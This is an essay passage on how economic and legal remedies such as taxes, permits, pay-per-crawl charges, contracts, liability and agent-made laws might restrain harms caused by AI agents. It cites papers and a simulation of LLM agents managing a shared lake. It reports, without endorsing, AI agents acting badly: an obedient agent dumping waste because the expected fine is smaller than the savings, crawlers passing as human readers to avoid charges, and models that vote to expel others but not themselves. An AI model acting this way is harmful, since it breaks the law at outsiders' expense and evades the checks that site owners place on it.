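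An AI agent that obeyed its owner in everything would treat legal penalties as ordinary business expenses. Suppose dumping waste saves the owner $100,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so the agent dumps the waste. A human driver could well refuse for fear of prison, but AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, as an article in Lawfare points out. O'Keefe and colleagues call such obedient agents "AI henchmen". They add that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, so developers can choose whether to build agents this obedient.

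The human driver is easy to overrate, too, as the garage mechanics in New York and the traders in the vaccine experiment showed. Besides, most of the harm in the mill example is lawful. A worker who refused to run an unfiltered mill would just lose his job. His right to refuse protects outsiders only after a legislature has forbidden the harm.

Most of the other restraints depend on politics in the same way. Taxes, permits, quotas and bans need a government willing to enforce them against companies that would rather not comply. Victims who sue need judges whose orders companies obey. Those who bargain need a legal right that the other side respects, or enough money to buy the other side out. Even the Swiss villagers who shared a pasture needed a government that let them make their own rules.

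Strikes and boycotts depend less on government, though a hostile one can ban them. But they require people to have labour to withhold or money to spend, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could erode that leverage. The ranchers of Shasta County, who dealt with stray cattle without the law, come closest to an exception, but they needed their neighbours' goodwill. An AI company doesn't need the goodwill of a volunteer whose website it has overloaded.

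Nearly every remedy that has worked against firms would be unavailable if people lost political power. But keeping that power doesn't guarantee that they will use it to protect outsiders. Canadian and Australian voters had plenty of it when their governments dropped carbon charges.

Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state. People who live on a government payment have less to bargain with than people whose taxes keep the government running, and an official who can stop the payment has power over them. The income would still be worth having, since people with money can buy things, move house and hire lawyers. But it protects them only as long as they can vote out a government that threatens to cut it.

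Critch hopes businesses that serve humans, such as healthcare and farming, will grow rich enough from AI to lobby for laws that keep their customers alive and well. This resembles how Sweden's cleaner power plants came to benefit from the charge on nitrogen oxides. A reader asked how such influence could last if people had no economic, political or military power to back it. Critch answered that it couldn't, and that people must keep some power over machines to survive.

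Another commenter on the same essay, which was also posted as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, was more hopeful. The commenter argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder task may be getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. The commenter also thought AI could help with both. This argument is good where the harm would also reach the powerful, but the volunteers who check false bug reports can't rely on it, because the people with the most power to help them lose nothing when those reports arrive.

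## Would these remedies restrain AI agents?

Lost jobs might hurt the powerful, while false bug reports don't. A worker who loses her job to an AI agent spends less, including at other firms that are replacing their workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this and tests taxes, transfers and bargaining on the same hypothetical firms.

In dollars, their example has seven firms with 100 tasks each, and each task employs one worker at $100 a day. An AI agent can do a task for $30, which saves $70. Fitting agents into the business costs almost nothing for the easiest task and $1 a day more for each additional task, so the 65th costs $65. A displaced worker makes up $30 of her lost wage from other work or benefits. She would have spent half of the missing $70 on the seven firms' products, so the firms together lose $35 in sales, or $5 each.

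A firm that considers only its own profit therefore automates until the next task costs $65 to convert, which happens at 65 tasks. To maximize their joint profit, the seven firms would count the whole $35 in lost sales and each stop at 35 tasks. A tax of $30 a day on each automated task, equal to the sales that its rivals lose, would lead each firm to stop at 35 tasks on its own.

| Firms | Tasks automated, out of 100 | Tax that closes the gap | What automation adds to each firm's daily profit, without the tax |
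|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | $0 | $613 |
| Two | 52.5 | $17.50 | $459 |
| Seven | 65 | $30 | $163 |
| Very many | nearly 70 | nearly $35 | almost nothing |

With l for the lost sales per task, N for the number of firms and k for how steeply the cost of fitting in agents rises, the share of tasks automated in excess is

l(1 − 1/N)/k

If the wage is 1, then l is 0.35 and k is 1, and seven firms automate 0.30 too much. The firms share the resulting loss, which grows with the number of firms, as it does when more boats join a fishery. With very many firms, competition to automate eliminates everything the owners could have gained.

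Stopping at 35 tasks would still leave 35 workers at each firm $70 a day poorer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a second term, which doesn't depend on the number of firms, for a planner who also values workers' income. If the planner values a dollar for a worker as much as 25 cents for an owner, firms should automate 17.5 tasks, half as many as a monopolist would. At 50 cents or more, they shouldn't automate any. The workers' lost income is much closer to outside harm, because the firms as a group profit from the automation that causes it and would not agree to stop.

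The calculation leaves out what buyers gain, though. In the model, firms make as many goods as before, so when people spend less, prices fall, and anyone who still has a job gets the same goods for less money. To that extent, the firms' lost sales are a transfer to buyers, like the profits that sellers lose in a price war. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and wages, and they acknowledge that such totals understate what people gain when AI also raises output. Society's real loss is the work of people who can't find another job. The case for the tax therefore seems stronger as a way to help workers than as a way to help owners.

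The model is also limited to one industry in one period, with identical firms. Wages are fixed in the main version. In another version, they fall as layoffs spread, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If an agent produces more than the worker it replaces, firms also automate to take customers from each other, and the tax has to be higher than $30.

The size of the tax also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they soon earn as much as before, the right tax is zero. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect too much automation, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. But they say layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show up in profits.

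Even owners who understood all this might oppose the tax. It would collect $1,050 a day from each of the seven firms, while each would gain only $450 a day from the end of the race. Owners would come out ahead only if the government refunded more than $600 a day to each firm, much as Sweden refunds its charge on nitrogen oxides. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the money on displaced workers, which is fairer but gives the owners a reason to fight the tax.

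### A pact among the seven firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining would fail here even without transaction costs, because firms have no incentive to keep a deal. Each firm earns the most by automating 65 tasks, whatever the others do, so a promise to stop at 35 isn't credible.

That is true of a bare promise, but Coase was writing about contracts that courts enforce. A firm that broke the deal while its six rivals kept it would gain $450 a day, so a contract with a penalty of $500 a day would keep it to 35 tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rule out such a contract partly because rivals can't observe or verify how much a firm has automated. But the cost of checking and enforcing a deal is a transaction cost. If a trustworthy auditor could count automated tasks cheaply, that obstacle would disappear.

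Free-riding is a better reason for pessimism. Suppose the courts enforce every contract, and six of the seven firms sign. Together they bear six-sevenths of the lost sales, so each stops at 40 tasks, and automation adds $475 a day to its profit. The seventh firm automates 65 tasks and gains $913 a day, compared with $613 if it had signed. As with the hundred residents and their filter, every firm would like to be the one left out, and the other six would still sign.

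A tax avoids this because the seventh firm can't decline to pay it. A tax authority can also demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals would never see. And a tax doesn't risk breaching competition law, which might well treat a pact that keeps prices up as a cartel.

### What a government could measure

Someone would still have to count the automated tasks. An agent that drafts letters for a clerk may replace a tenth of her job, or none of it if she then writes more letters. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that replacing workers is hard to distinguish from helping them, and compares several things that are easier to measure, including tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

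| What the government taxes | Who already has the figures | What the tax misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Companies that sell access to models | Training, and models that a firm runs for itself |
| Computing bought from data centres | The data centres that sell it | Companies that build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water | Utilities | How much harm each unit does in that place |
| Profits | Tax authorities | How the firm earned them |

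A tax on profits raises money but hardly changes what firms do. In the layoff model, the number of tasks that maximizes a firm's profit is the same before and after such a tax.

A tax on tokens could even make things worse. Suppose one agent uses 10,000 tokens to write a bug report and sends it unchecked, while another uses a further 50,000 to test whether the flaw is real. The second agent spares a volunteer two hours of work but is taxed six times as much. A tax on paper instead of waste gives a mill no reason to fit a filter, but a tax on tokens could actively discourage checking, much as a tax on filters would discourage mills from fitting them.

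Electricity is a better base when the harm comes from the power supply. Faivre and Cen note, however, that a gallon of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object that an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would penalise those that run on clean energy.

Some American states have started to act. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's regulator addressed a narrower problem, which is that other customers end up paying for lines a utility builds for a data centre that then uses less power than planned. Large data centres in Ohio must now pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts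 and uses 50 pays for 85, whereas a tax on electricity use would charge it for only 50. Ohio's rule therefore addresses the harm more directly, although its critics see flaws in it.

Computing is also much easier to move than a paper mill. Because a company can train a model in another state or country, Faivre and Cen suggest also taxing customers' use of AI. Customers are less likely to move. They also see a political advantage in taxes, because Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need more. But AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, while the people a tax would protect are scattered.

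Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax is right at all for some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Taxing these harms would imply that a firm may violate people's rights as long as it pays.

### A cap that grows with the industry

Bornstein and Bedi would use tradable permits instead. The government would give large AI companies free allowances for the electricity they use to run their models for customers, and a company that didn't need all its allowances could sell the rest. They would exempt training because they fear that capping it would hold back research.

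They prove that a company uses less computing when it has to pay for extra allowances and can sell spare ones. In one version of their model, an allowance price three times the ordinary cost of computing cuts its use by half. But the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, and their rule for handing out allowances does not fix it:

allowance = the company's own computing × a benchmark for electricity per computation × an adjustment

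Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, with a benchmark of one megawatt-hour per unit and no adjustment. The first needs 0.8 megawatt-hours per unit and the second needs 1.2, so the first sells its 20 spare allowances to the second. If both companies double their computing, they receive twice as many allowances, and their total electricity use rises from 200 megawatt-hours to 400 without either company breaking a limit.

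A company that exactly meets the benchmark has no reason to compute less, since each extra unit brings its own allowance. Basing allowances on past years would only delay the extra allowances. The scheme rewards efficiency, much as Canada's carbon price for industry does, which could be worthwhile. To limit the total, the government would have to fix the number of allowances in advance. Even then, a megawatt-hour used to produce a million false bug reports would need the same allowance as one used to find real flaws.

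### Charging crawlers by the page

A website can charge more directly for the harm crawlers cause. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, offers a service called pay-per-crawl that lets a site's owner charge crawlers for access. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, liken this to a Pigouvian tax, since whoever causes the traffic pays for it. The charge is also a private bargain, because the owner sets the price and keeps the money.

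Suppose an AI company's crawler copies a million pages from a site every week, although only 50,000 of them have changed. If each request costs the site a hundredth of a cent and the owner charges exactly that, the company pays $100 a week to copy everything or $5 to copy only the changed pages. Software that tracks changes might cost the company $20 a week. The company has little reason to pay for the software without the charge, but once the charge applies, the software saves it $75 a week, and it would use the software whatever its rivals did.

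But a site owner can charge only the crawlers he recognises, so one that passes for a human reader gets in free. He may also charge far more than the traffic costs him. A big AI company could afford a price that would shut out an archivist or a small research group. And once sites charge crawlers by the page, someone will probably fill a site with worthless pages to collect the fees.

### Agents that bargain for people

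Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cut the cost of searching, negotiating and checking that people keep their word, which could make many other deals worthwhile. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months.

Licences for training data are a promising case. AI companies and content owners had made about 280 such deals by April 2026, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). One with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Individual writers and artists have mostly had to accept whatever their publishers negotiate. Jurcys and Fenwick imagine a novelist whose own AI agent lets researchers use her books for free and charges commercial users 10 cents.

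Cheaper bargaining would make a real difference here. If a blogger's posts are worth $2 to an AI company and she would accept $1, neither side will hire lawyers to settle the price, but two AI agents might settle it for a cent. Each writer can sell separately, so nobody has to wait for the others to sign.

Such deals need a settled legal right, however. In one American case that Faivre and Cen cite, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, which requires no permission, though many other cases are still open. A company that is allowed to copy a novel without permission has little reason to pay even 10 cents for it. Even if it needed permission, it could do without almost any single book, so most authors would have little bargaining power.

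Making negotiation easier doesn't prevent free-riding, because the seventh firm would still stay out of the pact. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how agents might read each other's code before deciding what to do, which people can't do. Each of the seven firms could run an agent programmed to automate only 35 tasks if the other six have the same program, and 65 if they don't. A firm that stayed out would then gain $163 a day instead of $913. It would join, because joining would gain it $613.

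This works only if the owners can't change the programs. Once the seventh firm had refused, the other six would want to rewrite their programs and form a smaller pact, which would earn them $475 each instead of $163. If the seventh firm expects that, it refuses. The program must also control how many tasks the firm automates, or the owner can use one agent to sign the pact and another to automate.

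Hold-out could get worse, because owners can choose how stubborn their agents are. If a deal would be worth £100 in total to the confectioner and the doctor, but each has told his agent never to settle for less than £60, the deal fails and neither gains anything. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could turn into a race to the bottom, with each owner choosing a tougher agent than the last.

### Paying agents to stop

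When something becomes easier to do, people also do more of it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Each applicant gains from having AI write a tailored letter for every vacancy, but employers then have to read far more letters and find it harder to pick the right person.

Paying AI agents for restraint is risky for victims because a new agent may cost only a few cents. Paying mills to pollute less also attracts new mills, but the expense of building one limits their number. If a website offered $10 to every crawler that stayed away, people would create crawlers just to collect the money. For factories, Gene Mumy proposed paying only those that already existed. Applying that rule to agents would require knowing which ones already existed, which is hard when one person can run a thousand agents under a thousand names.

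Shahidi and colleagues discuss ways of proving that a separate person is behind each account, which one project does by scanning people's irises. They think such systems could stop fake identities but would need very wide adoption to change much. Until then, it is safer to give the right to the victim and charge the agent for each request, because the agent then pays the same total for its requests however many names it uses.

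### Finding an owner who can pay

Anyone suing over an AI agent's actions also needs to know whom to sue. Governments have long needed to identify the people they deal with. Hadfield and Koh recount that the Qin rulers of ancient China imposed surnames on their subjects in the fourth century BC, partly to tax them. One possibility they discuss is to let an AI agent make contracts only if it is registered to a person or firm that is responsible for everything it does.

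That would help a business whose supplier's agent cheated it. It might not help the owner of an overloaded website, because a crawler copies pages without making a contract with anyone. Registration would have to cover agents that only visit a site, and the site would need a way to block unregistered ones. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where nobody checks for registration.

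A victim who can name the agent's owner may still lose in court. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that an employer or client is usually liable only for acts within the authority he gave. An owner who told his agent to make a million dollars can say that he never asked it to flood a hospital's website. Holding him liable anyway would push him to choose a safer agent, though the company that built the agent probably knows far more about how it behaves.

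The other possibility they raise is to treat an agent somewhat like a company, with its own money that a court could seize. Without a further rule, this would recreate the problem of the firm that can't pay for the harm it does, because an owner could give each of a hundred agents only $1,000 and lose no more than that if one of them caused harm.

Compulsory insurance could help, as it did with small oil producers in Texas, but an insurer needs a record of how often AI agents do damage. That record has to be kept on the owner rather than the agent, because an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one with a clean history.

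### Agents that write their own laws

Swiss villagers and Turkish fishermen managed shared resources by making their own rules, and agents may be able to do something similar. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put five agents in charge of a simulated lake for 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round and starved once its savings ran out. After fishing, the agents could talk and propose laws written as short computer programs. The software tested each law and showed the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the law, the software applied it automatically from then on.

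When the lake could replace 50 fish a round, well above the 35 the agents needed, self-rule seemed to help. The group got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% when the agents could talk but not make laws. With 40 runs of each kind and several comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could replace only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Limits on catches could not save all five, because each needed seven fish. Almost every group failed, with or without laws. The agents drafted laws to expel a member but voted nearly all of them down. Across all versions of the lake, limits on catches passed 35.4% of the time, while laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed 1.6% of the time.

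It is hard to call this simply a failure, since most people would hesitate to vote for a neighbour's death. But self-interest also played a part. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion law 85% of the time when the preview showed that the law would expel another agent, and 3% of the time when it showed that the law would expel the agent that wrote it.

Rehm also gave the group a shared reserve of 100 fish at the start. If the agents looked after the lake, the shortfall was at most seven fish a round, or 84 over the whole game, so the reserve was enough to feed everyone. The agents had to pass a law to share it out. The group survived without starvation in 27.5% of runs, up from 2.5%, nearly always with all five members still there. The other groups failed even though the reserve was large enough.

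The software enforced every law, so these agents could not cheat. Agents with separate owners would lack that advantage. Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions could raise its willingness to vote for its own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so whoever writes the instructions may have more influence over such a vote than the agents' discussion does.

No outsiders depended on the lake, so the experiment couldn't show how agents treat them, but one result is still worrying. Rehm took an expulsion law from one of the games and put it to the vote again in different forms. When the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same law would expel someone only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55% were. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the gap, although most of them described the expulsion in their own words. A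 vote affecting the town below the mills would usually resemble the second case, because the harm comes later and the ballot names no resident.
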